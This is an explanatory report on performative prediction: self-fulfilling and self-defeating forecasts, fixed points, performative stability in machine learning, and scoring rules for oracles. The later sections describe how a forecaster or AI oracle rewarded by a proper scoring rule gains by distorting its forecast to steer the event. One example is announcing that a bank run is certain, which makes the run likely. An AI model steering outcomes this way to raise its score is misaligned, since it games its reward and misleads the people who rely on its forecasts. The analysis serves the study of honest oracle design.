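# Performative prediction: forecasts that change what they predict, and whether they can be made coherent

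## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. Weather forecasts are hardly ever performative, because people's responses to them don't affect the weather. Forecasts about people often are, because people read them and act on them. A published poll can shift votes, and a published estimate that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it. A forecaster can therefore make her own forecast wrong by publishing it. She has to ask whether any probability would still be correct once published and, if several would, which one to publish.

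### A newspaper and a bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The system is an oracle, which means it answers questions and takes no other action. A human expert can be an oracle too, but the interest in artificial ones comes from AI safety, where researchers have proposed them as a less dangerous design than systems that pursue their own goals.

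What readers do with the figure goes into a reaction function. For each answer the newspaper might print, the reaction function f gives the probability that the run would then have. Where the answer is a single number p, the function is written g(p), and for this bank it is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints a 0.3 probability of a bank run, the actual probability becomes 0.246. If it prints 0, the probability is 0.081, and if it prints 1, the probability is 0.946. Oesterheld and colleagues treat these values as what a well-informed forecaster believes would happen after each announcement. If the forecaster knows the depositors well enough, these beliefs match the actual probabilities.

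The newspaper could also print nothing. The baseline is the probability of the event when the oracle gives no answer. Jobst Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes it as f(∅), the reaction to an empty answer; here it is shortened to a. The formula for g does not determine the baseline, because g applies only to published forecasts, so suppose that it is 0.2. A forecaster who studied the bank and told nobody her estimate would be right to believe 0.2. If she published that figure, it would mildly reassure depositors and lower the probability to g(0.2) = 0.158, making her forecast wrong.

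### Numbers that come true when announced

Three forecasts are correct once announced. At p = 0.1, the factor (p − 0.1) is zero, so the whole product is zero and g(0.1) = 0.1. The same happens at 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of g, if g(p) = p, which means that announcing p makes it the true probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest only if it is a fixed point, because a reader can then plan on the announced number as it stands. If the number could be far from the probability that results from announcing it, she could conclude nothing from it. They add that one might want more from an oracle than honesty in this sense. In the bank example, a newspaper would be equally honest printing 0.1 or 0.9, but printing 0.9 would very probably destroy the bank.

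With this reaction function, the newspaper's announcement is never off by more than 0.081, the error at p = 0, even though the truth ranges from 0.08 to 0.95 depending on what the newspaper announces. Someone who checked the newspaper only for accuracy would find small errors at most and would miss nearly all of its influence.

### Stability and basins

Suppose the newspaper does not know the fixed points and has to look for one. It starts with some number, works out the probability that would result from publishing it, takes that as its new number, and repeats. Whether this leads to a given fixed point depends on the slope of g there. If the current number is off by a small amount e, the next one is off by roughly the slope times e, so errors shrink when the slope is between −1 and 1 and grow when it is outside that range.

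For this g the slopes take one line each. At a fixed point, the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the two factors that are not zero there:

- at 0.1: 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4
- at 0.6: 1 − 1.5 × (0.5) × (−0.3) = 1.225
- at 0.9: 1 − 1.5 × (0.8) × (0.3) = 0.64

So 0.1 and 0.9 are stable. Near 0.1, each round of correction removes about 60% of the remaining error, and near 0.9 it removes about 36%. Near 0.6, each round increases the error by about 22%. The forecast 0.6 is self-consistent, but a newspaper that printed 0.61 by mistake and then corrected its forecast would move further from 0.6.

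Here are two runs of the procedure, one from each side of 0.6.

| Rounds of correction | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

Every starting value below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and every starting value above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The starting values that lead to a fixed point are called its basin. The baseline of 0.2 is in the basin of 0.1, so a newspaper that started with what it would believe if it published nothing, and then corrected for its readers' reactions, would arrive at 0.1. If the baseline were 0.65, the same procedure would lead to 0.9. A small difference between starting values on opposite sides of 0.6 therefore becomes a difference of 0.8 in the probability of a run.

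The procedure assumes that readers react to the tenth number exactly as they would have if it had been the first. Real depositors will not, since those who withdrew their money on Monday do not put it back on Tuesday because the newspaper has revised its figure. The natural reading is that the forecaster makes the corrections on paper before publishing anything.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

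The bank's reaction function rises: the higher the published forecast, the more likely a run. (It dips by about 0.0001 between p = 0 and p = 0.007, which is too small to matter here.) A forecast with a rising reaction function is self-fulfilling in the sense that raising the forecast makes the event more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

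Their example of the opposite is a traffic forecast. A service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route, and it fills up. The forecast is self-defeating because a jam becomes less likely as the announced probability of one rises. Suppose the probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8p when the service announces p. Announcing 0.1 then produces a jam with probability 0.82, and announcing 0.82 produces one with probability 0.244. If the service keeps updating its forecast to the resulting probability, it overshoots by less each time and converges to 0.5, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces.

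A self-defeating forecast can be far off, as the announcement of 0.1 is, but its falling reaction function never has more than one fixed point, because a falling line can cross the rising line g(p) = p only once. A self-fulfilling forecast may be off by very little, but its rising reaction function can have several fixed points, so most of the difficulty in choosing an answer comes from rising reactions.

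The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which also uses a bank as an example. In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent until a rumour of insolvency makes depositors withdraw their money, and by the next day the rumour is true. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Unlike the definition of a fixed point, his definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. In the terms above, his bank had a low baseline, and the rumour acted as an announcement above 0.6.

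Later writers loosened or widened the idea. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", because it is often hard to say what the facts were before anyone held a belief about them. He asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which amounts to asking whether the reaction function is not flat. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflects the facts. An oracle that knows its own reaction function does not make this mistake, though its readers may. The philosopher Karl Popper had coined "Oedipus effect", in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. Biggs lists this as another name for Merton's idea, but Popper's definition is broader and covers the traffic forecast as well as the bank. Kopec (2011), in *A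 More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, recasts the subject in terms of probability, as this report does. An announcement need not bring an event about or prevent it, only make it more or less likely.

Merton also noticed that after the collapse, the prophet points to it as proof that he was right all along, and the same applies to oracles. Suppose one newspaper prints 0.9 for a hundred banks like this one, and about ninety of them suffer runs. Another prints 0.1 for a hundred such banks, and about ten suffer runs. Both newspapers have excellent records, but neither record shows that about eighty of the runs happened because the first newspaper printed 0.9 instead of 0.1.

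### Paying a forecaster for the truth

People use forecasting records to reward forecasters and to train AI systems that forecast. The standard tool is a scoring rule, which gives the forecaster a score based on the probability she reported and what happened. A scoring rule is proper if reporting her true probability gives her the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. Both definitions assume that the report does not affect the event.

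One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. Take twice the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, then subtract the squares of the probabilities she gave to all the outcomes. Say rain tomorrow has probability 0.3, whatever anyone reports. A report of 0.3 scores 0.6 − (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.02 if it rains and 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it stays dry, so she expects

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.58.

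A report of 0.5 scores 0.5 in either case, and a report of 0.1 also scores 0.5 on average. In general, if the true probability is q, reporting p makes her average score 2(p − q)² worse than reporting q would, so she does best to report q.

That reasoning holds q still while p varies. For the bank, q is g(p), and it moves whenever p does.

### Existence, uniqueness and incentive

It is easy to run three questions together at this point.

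A self-consistent forecast does not always exist. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the announced probability of a jam is 0.5 or higher, which lowers the true probability to 0.2, and otherwise crowd onto it, which raises the true probability to 0.8. No announced probability matches the one it produces, because the drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. Economists showed in the 1950s that a reaction function without jumps always has at least one fixed point, and therefore a self-consistent forecast.

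The bank example has three fixed points, so proving that one exists is not enough to determine what the newspaper should print. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a condition that rules out more than one: any change in the announced probability must move the actual probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The bank fails this condition because between 0.3 and about 0.77, each extra percentage point in the published forecast raises the actual probability by more than a point, which allows the second and third fixed points.

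A forecaster who knows every fixed point may still score better by reporting something else. In the bank example, a forecaster scored by the quadratic rule expects 0.82 from either of the honest reports, 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.892 from announcing that a run is certain, although the probability of a run would then be 0.946. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with exactly one fixed point where a different report scores better.

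Researchers have responded in four ways. Some keep the single number and look for conditions under which a self-consistent one, or fixed point, exists and a forecaster can find it. Others change how the forecaster is rewarded, so that she gains by reporting a fixed point and, ideally, gains nothing by choosing one fixed point over another. A third group excludes the forecast's own effects by asking the oracle how likely the event would be if nobody ever read the answer. Heitzig accepts that the forecast will affect people, since they consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. He has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule chosen in advance, so that the oracle has no choice in what it reports.

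## The case for a single self-consistent number

### Morgenstern's objection

In 1928, long before anyone looked for self-consistent forecasts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, a forecast with enough authority and reach makes people change what they buy, plant or invest, and those changes alter the outcome so that the forecast no longer fits. Morgenstern thought that this problem affected predictions about society at large and separated them from predictions about nature.

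*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard example from the philosopher R. C. Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never comes.

Suppose wheat would sell for $4 a bushel if the economist published no forecast, but if he publishes a forecast of P, the growers' reaction makes the actual price 9 − 0.5P. If he forecasts $4, wheat sells for $7. If he forecasts $6, wheat sells for $6, so one forecast comes true, as in the traffic example. Morgenstern was correct that a forecast made for an undisturbed market fails once it is published, but it does not follow that every forecast fails.

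### The reply of 1954

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when a public prediction could come true even if people acted on it. Their paper, *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which nobody acts on. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

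Bandwagon voters move towards the candidate the forecast favours, and underdog voters move towards the other one. Suppose a candidate would win 45% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. In an electorate with bandwagon voters, suppose she loses half a point for every point by which her forecast share falls short of 50%. A forecast of 45% then leads to a result of 42.5%, but a forecast of 40% leads to a result of exactly 40%. In an electorate with underdog voters, suppose she gains a quarter of a point for every point of shortfall. A forecast of 45% then leads to a result of 46.25%, and a forecast of 46% leads to a result of 46%. A pollster can therefore publish an accurate forecast in either electorate, although with bandwagon voters it leaves her five points worse off than if he had published nothing.

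To pick the right number, the pollster has to know how voters will react. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that he does know this if he can predict at all. In the passage Harel quotes, they reason that anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already understand how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how they will react to a public one. Beyond this, they required only that the quantity have a lower and an upper limit and that the reaction function be continuous, meaning it has no jumps. They believed the world normally meets both conditions.

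### Why a continuous reaction has a self-consistent forecast

For a single probability, the proof takes a few lines. Let g be a continuous reaction function on the numbers from 0 to 1, with values in the same range, and let

h(p) = g(p) − p

be the amount by which the true probability exceeds the announced one. At p = 0 this is g(0), which cannot be negative. At p = 1 it is g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem of calculus. At that point g(p) = p.

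Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise. Someone draws a square and its diagonal from bottom left to top right, then joins a point on the left side to a point on the right side without leaving the square or lifting the pencil. The line has to touch the diagonal.

The proof also suggests a way to find a fixed point. For the bank in the previous section, h is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.024 at p = 0.5, so it crosses zero somewhere between them. Checking the midpoint and keeping the half where h changes sign narrows the interval to less than 0.001 in ten steps, and here the search converges to 0.1. This works however steep g is, whereas repeated correction can move away from a fixed point. But the forecaster has to know how people would react to numbers that she never publishes.

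With several outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to one. For three candidates, the possible lists form a triangle, and each corner is a forecast that one candidate is certain to win. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The triangle and its counterparts for more outcomes meet these conditions, so if the reaction is continuous, at least one list of probabilities is correct when announced. Halving an interval, which works for a single probability, has no equally simple counterpart for these lists.

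### What jumps do

The drivers in the previous section who avoided a road once its forecast reached 0.5 left no forecast that could come true. In the extreme form of that example, the event is certain if the announced probability is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise:

g(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, and g(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

Again no forecast is self-consistent, and a forecaster who keeps correcting herself alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

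Less extreme jumps are common, because institutions often act on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, and a student would graduate with probability 0.8 with help and 0.65 without it. No forecast of her chance is accurate, because if it is below 0.7 she gets help and her chance is 0.8, and if it is 0.7 or more she gets no help and her chance is 0.65.

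The size of the jump limits how wrong the forecaster has to be. A reaction function that misses the diagonal must jump from above it to below it, so the nearer end of the jump is at most half the jump's size from the diagonal. For the student, the jump is 0.15, so some forecast is off by no more than about 0.075. Announcing 0.7, for example, is off by 0.05. In the extreme example, the jump is 1 and the smallest possible error is 0.5.

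This helps in judging several objections that Harel collects against Grunberg and Modigliani. One is that vote shares are not continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 20% or 30% but not 25%. Another is that people round forecasts, so they react to 42.9% and 42.8752% in the same way. Both objections are correct and defeat the theorem as stated. But if the reaction moves in steps of one vote in a million, or half a percentage point, a forecast can still be correct to within half a step. Shoppers who buy at $39.99 but not at $40 are a more serious problem, since many of them may change their behaviour at the same price. Harel concludes that where continuity fails, one has to examine each case to find out whether a correct forecast exists. In each case, one should measure how many people share a threshold, because the individual jumps largely disappear in the total if the thresholds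 are spread out.

### When there is only one

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point but allows several, as in the bank example. There is only one if g meets the condition from the previous section, which means that its slope is less than 1 in absolute value everywhere. If p and q were two different fixed points, g(p) and g(q) would be as far apart as p and q are. But a function with such slopes always brings two points closer together, so g cannot have two fixed points.

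The same condition makes repeated correction converge from any starting value. A slope that stays below 1 guarantees uniqueness, but not convergence. For example, a reaction with a slope of −2 crosses the diagonal only once, but each time the forecaster corrects her number, she overshoots the crossing and ends up twice as far from it.

In 1961 the economist John Muth assumed that everyone's expectations are self-consistent, meaning that people expect the prices the model produces when they have those expectations. He called this rational expectations. Grunberg and Modigliani had asked whether a forecaster could find a fixed point, whereas rational expectations models assume that the market is already at one.

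### From a forecast to a trained model

Someone who trains a predictive model rarely knows the reaction function. She fits the model to past data, puts it to use, notices that its predictions have got worse, and fits it again to newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked where this leads, in the paper that founded performative prediction as a field of machine learning. (The paper is called *Performative Prediction*, and the later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner adds *Past and Future* to that title.)

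In their framework, a model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model. The function D, called the distribution map, corresponds to g in the single-number case. A loss function measures how bad a prediction was, and a model's risk on a distribution is its average loss on it.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk on the data it would itself produce than this model has on its own data. In symbols, a stable model θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over θ, where D(θ*) is the distribution of the data that θ* produces and stays fixed as θ varies. An optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the distribution changes with θ.

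An example from the paper shows the difference. People fall into two groups of equal size, x = +1 and x = −1. The model gives a person the probability 0.5 + θx, so a larger θ means more confident predictions. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The first 0.2 comes from a real difference between the groups, and the second is the strength of the reaction to the model (the paper leaves both as symbols). Suppose the model's owner starts with θ = 0 and refits the model by least squares after each round.

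| Round | θ | Prediction for x = +1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The limit is the stable model, and its predictions are self-consistent. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, predicts 0.833 for the first group, where the true probability is 0.767. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.1875) because its exaggerated predictions push people towards more predictable outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Moving to θ = 1/3 would raise the error by 0.007 on the data that the stable model produced, but the resulting shift in the data lowers it by 0.011.

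Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit in their parameters, the distributions of data they produce differ by at most ε, measured by the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the data identify that model clearly. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes by one unit.

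The proof starts with a change of size d in the model in use. The data then shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the remaining error falls to a fifth each time, as in the table.

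The result can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, let θ range from −1 to 1, let the outcome y be εθ with ε > 0, and let the loss be yθ, which has no curvature in θ. The only stable choice is θ = 0. If the owner starts at θ = 0.5, y is positive and the best reply is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best reply is θ = 1, and the model keeps swinging between −1 and 1 however small ε is.

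The paper also shows that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When the reaction is weak, it therefore matters little which of the two one looks for. In a simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when they adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot. The credit records were real, but the researchers programmed the reactions, so the simulation checks the mathematics and isn't evidence about how applicants behave.

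Stability is an easier goal than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's owner can check stability from data she already has, by asking whether any other model would have fitted them better. To check optimality, she would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Because the check for stability uses only the existing data, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they believe. They also warn that a stable model need not be self-consistent, since a model too simple to express the true probabilities can still be stable if it is the best of its kind on its own data.

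Recent work examines what can be learned from a sample. A company might test a traffic app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) work out how wrong the test can be if the first drivers react in ways that confirm the predictions and the wider population reacts in ways that refute them. Their guarantees weaken as more people change their behaviour in response to the model. Rodemann and colleagues still assume that this response is continuous.

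### Accuracy under any reaction

Perdomo, the first author of the 2020 paper, has since shown how to do without continuity. In his setting, a forecaster sees features x of a person, publishes a probability p, and then observes whether the event happens. The event's true probability may depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. He proves that the forecaster can always learn to make predictions that are accurate in a sense he defines, with a reasonable amount of data and computing time.

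Picture an auditor with a list of tests. Someone gives her the features and the published forecasts, together with either the real outcomes or fake ones, made by tossing for each forecast p a coin that lands heads with probability p. If none of her tests can tell the real outcomes from the fake ones, the forecasts have outcome indistinguishability. For yes-or-no events, this comes down to a condition on averages. Each test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the average of

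c(x, p) × (y − p)

must be close to zero, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the only test is c = 1, the average forecast has to match the overall frequency of the event, which is how Perdomo reads the demand that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon made. A test that equals 1 only for girls with forecasts near 0.7 checks whether about 70% of those girls graduate. The longer the list, the stricter the standard.

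The proof uses methods from research on forecasting against an adversary. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have known procedures that pass such tests in the long run even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to forecasts are no harder to forecast against than this adversary, so the same procedures work for them.

Before each forecast, one of these procedures, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, calculates a weighted sum S(p) of its past errors for every candidate number p, where an error is the outcome minus the forecast. The weights reflect how similar each past case's features are to the present ones and how close its published forecast was to p. If S(1) is zero or more, the procedure publishes 1, and if S(0) is zero or less, it publishes 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the procedure publishes a number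 where S is zero.

Such a number exists for the same reason that a continuous reaction crosses the diagonal. Here S has to be continuous, which the forecaster ensures by her choice of weights, so she needs no assumption about how people react. Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot reinforce the weighted sum of the old ones. The accumulated error after T forecasts therefore grows no faster than the square root of T, and the average error shrinks towards zero.

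Perdomo builds a finished predictor by saving the rule that the procedure used in each of n rounds, then picking one of the saved rules at random for each new person. With a hundred tests and a million rounds, his bound limits the error on every test to about 0.02, with 95% confidence. Schools and hospitals may see enough cases for this, at least with fewer tests, but a newspaper writing about one bank does not. Each round of learning also involves issuing a real forecast, which has consequences.

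None of this contradicts the example in which the event is certain below 0.5 and impossible from 0.5 upwards. A forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 0.499 or 0.5. The event would then happen half the time, close to her average forecast of 0.4995, but it would happen every time she published 0.499 and never when she published 0.5. An auditor who looked at the two numbers separately would see that both are badly wrong. She passes only if the tests vary so gradually with p that they barely distinguish 0.499 from 0.5. Perdomo writes in his introduction that such forecasts can pass all bounded tests, but his theorem covers only tests that are continuous in p. The forecaster is not honest in the sense of the previous section, because a reader who planned on either number would be misled every time. The theorem therefore shows only that a forecaster can be accurate on average over many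 forecasts, and Morgenstern's doubt about the individual forecast still applies wherever the reaction jumps over the diagonal.

Perdomo himself doubts that accuracy in his sense is valuable in itself. For yes-or-no outcomes, he proves that with suitable tests it implies performative stability under squared error, which nobody had previously established for such a general class of reactions with jumps. He then constructs a case where accuracy leads to the worst possible score. The true probability is p + 0.01 if the forecaster publishes a p of up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 if she publishes a higher p. Randomizing between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test. But the event is then close to a coin toss, so her average squared error is about 0.25, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

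How much this counts against accuracy depends on what the forecast is for. Squared error is the same 0.01 for an announcement that makes the event almost certain and for one that nearly prevents it. If the event is a student's graduation, the school cares very much which of the two it gets. Perdomo suggests including such goals in the loss function, but then somebody has to choose them. Choosing among several fixed points raises the same difficulty.

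### Unforeseen and hostile reactions

One more way to defend Morgenstern's objection is to question Grunberg and Modigliani's assumptions that the forecaster can work out how people will react and that people do not set out to prove her wrong. Harel examines both.

He calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true until people came to believe one and their reaction made it false. This definition compares predictions at different times, so nobody has to guess what would have happened without the belief. But he still requires that the reaction was enough to make the prediction false, and nobody can establish that from a record of hits and misses. He sets self-fulfilling predictions aside because a reaction that makes a prediction come true cannot stop anyone from predicting correctly. That is right, but the newspaper still has three correct forecasts and no way to choose between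 them.

A reaction can be impossible to foresee because it is inventive. In Harel's example, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, correctly judging that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents one that can. Harel holds that a correct public prediction is never possible in such cases, since nobody can define a reaction function that includes inventions not yet made. This seems too strong for probabilistic forecasts. The physicist could have announced a 90% chance of impact, leaving 10% for something nobody had thought of, and over many such forecasts those probabilities might be about right. Harel also grants that people invent things without a forecast to prompt them, so invention complicates private predictions too, although a forecast of disaster makes invention more likely.

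Hostile reactions are harder to answer. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that nobody can make a correct public prediction of what someone will do if that person wants it to fail and can act after hearing it. They compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show her coin first, but thought the problem "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel disagrees. Suppose a ministry caps the price of wheat and its economist predicts how much farmers will grow at that price. The farmers could deliberately grow less, accepting a loss for one season, so that the shortage discredits the economist and the minister raises the cap. Shortages often follow price caps, but economists have other explanations for them, and Harel admits that firms doing this would hide it.

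People who have complete control over an event and want to refute the forecast would make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, which is the extreme jump described earlier. Few opponents have so much control. If a hostile group can only move the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it will choose 0.6 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.4 otherwise, so a forecaster who announces 0.5 is wrong by 0.1. This is the smallest error she can achieve with a single number, and the group cannot make it larger.

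## The case for changing how forecasters are rewarded

As the bank example showed, a forecaster who knows a self-consistent answer may still score higher by announcing a different one. A proper scoring rule rewards her for accuracy, but she also scores higher when the event is easy to predict. If her forecast influences the event, she can give up a little accuracy to make the event more predictable. Some researchers have looked for scoring rules that remove this incentive. Others keep the rule and change how the forecaster is trained, or reward her based on how she does against a competitor.

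### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose that announcing p gives an event the probability

g(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6).

Each extra percentage point in the forecast makes the event 0.3 percentage points more likely, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who announces 0.6 expects a score of 0.52. If she announces 0.675, the event has probability 0.6225 and she expects 0.5245, her highest possible expected score.

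If the true probability is q, an honest report has an expected score of q² + (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 0.5 and rises as q approaches 0 or 1. As before, reporting p instead of q lowers her expected score by 2(p − q)². By announcing 0.675 she moves q from 0.6 to 0.6225, which adds 0.0100 to the honest score, and her error of 0.0525 subtracts 0.0055. Some exaggeration would raise her expected score even if readers reacted less, because for small moves away from 0.6 the gain grows in proportion to the move, while the penalty grows with its square.

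When the reaction is self-defeating, she shades her forecast the other way, understating the event's probability to make the event more likely. With a slope of −0.3 instead of 0.3, her best report is about 0.581, and the event then has probability 0.606.

Different scoring rules give different numbers, but no strictly proper rule removes the forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome. Let G(q) be the expected score for honestly reporting a probability q. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a curve G that bends upwards everywhere. Someone who reports p when the true probability is q expects a score equal to the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so honesty gives the highest expected score as long as the report doesn't change q. But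 a curve that bends upwards cannot be flat, so some true probabilities give higher expected scores than others, and a forecaster who can move q will try to move it towards those.

A self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be her best report only if one of two coincidences occurs. Either the reaction is flat at that point, so that she can't move q by a small change in her report, or the curve G is flat there, so that moving q gains her nothing. The traffic service described earlier is an example of the second, since its self-consistent forecast is 0.5, where the quadratic score's curve is flat. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that optimal reports are almost never fixed points, in the sense that such coincidences have probability zero if the reaction function comes from a smooth random process that does not favour any particular value or slope. The result doesn't establish how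 far optimal reports are from fixed points, which matters because a forecast that misses by a thousandth would do little harm.

### How large the error can be

For a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the error is

p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

Here g′(p) is the slope of the reaction, which measures how much influence the forecaster has. G′(p) is the slope of the honest-score curve, which is how much she gains per unit increase in the event's probability. G″(p) is the curvature, which determines how much score she loses by misreporting. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error in the example is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525.

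Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the error that also covers events with more than two outcomes and forecasts of 0 or 1. If the true probability moves by at most L for each unit of change in the forecast, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′|/G″. For a yes-or-no event, the limit is L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

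If L is below 1, dividing the limit on the error by 1 − L gives a limit on the forecast's distance from the fixed point. This second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a reaction like the following. Let g(p) = 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − p) for p up to 0.8, and let g(p) = 0.8 for higher p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, but the best report under the quadratic score is 0, which makes the true probability 0.024. The forecaster is off by less than three percentage points, but she has nearly prevented an event that would have been likely if she had been honest.

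### Rules that come close to honesty

By the error formula, a curve with a small G′/G″ everywhere keeps the error small. For the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most L/K, and a designer who knows L can make it as small as she likes by raising K. The table applies several rules to the example with slope 0.3. Its last column compares the expected score lost to a small misreport of a given size when the true probability is near 2/3 with the loss when it is near 1/2.

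| Scoring rule | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Cost near 2/3 relative to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.666 | 0.620 | 0.046 | 1.1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 0.030 | 5.3 |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.010 | 148 |
| Exponential, K = 300 | 0.6014 | 0.6004 | 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ |

As the last column shows, the designer can bring the error down to a thousandth only by making mistakes near 2/3 matter astronomically more than mistakes near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could pay a human expert on such a scale, and that an AI system trained this way might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. They also prove that for any rule that keeps the error below ε for every reaction of strength L, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights on mistakes grows exponentially as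 ε shrinks, even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. This is roughly because G″ has to be at least L/ε times G′, so G′ must grow by a fixed proportion over each small step.

An exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference among fixed points. Because its curve always rises, the newspaper predicting a bank run would score highest by printing almost exactly 0.9, which would make a run very likely. If the designer relabels the outcomes so that the curve falls, the newspaper will print almost exactly 0.1, so she has to know in advance which outcome she wants. The quadratic rule gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score, but no strictly proper rule makes the forecaster indifferent among all three fixed points. Because G bends upwards, a fixed point that lies between others, as 0.6 does here, always has a lower expected score than at least one of them.

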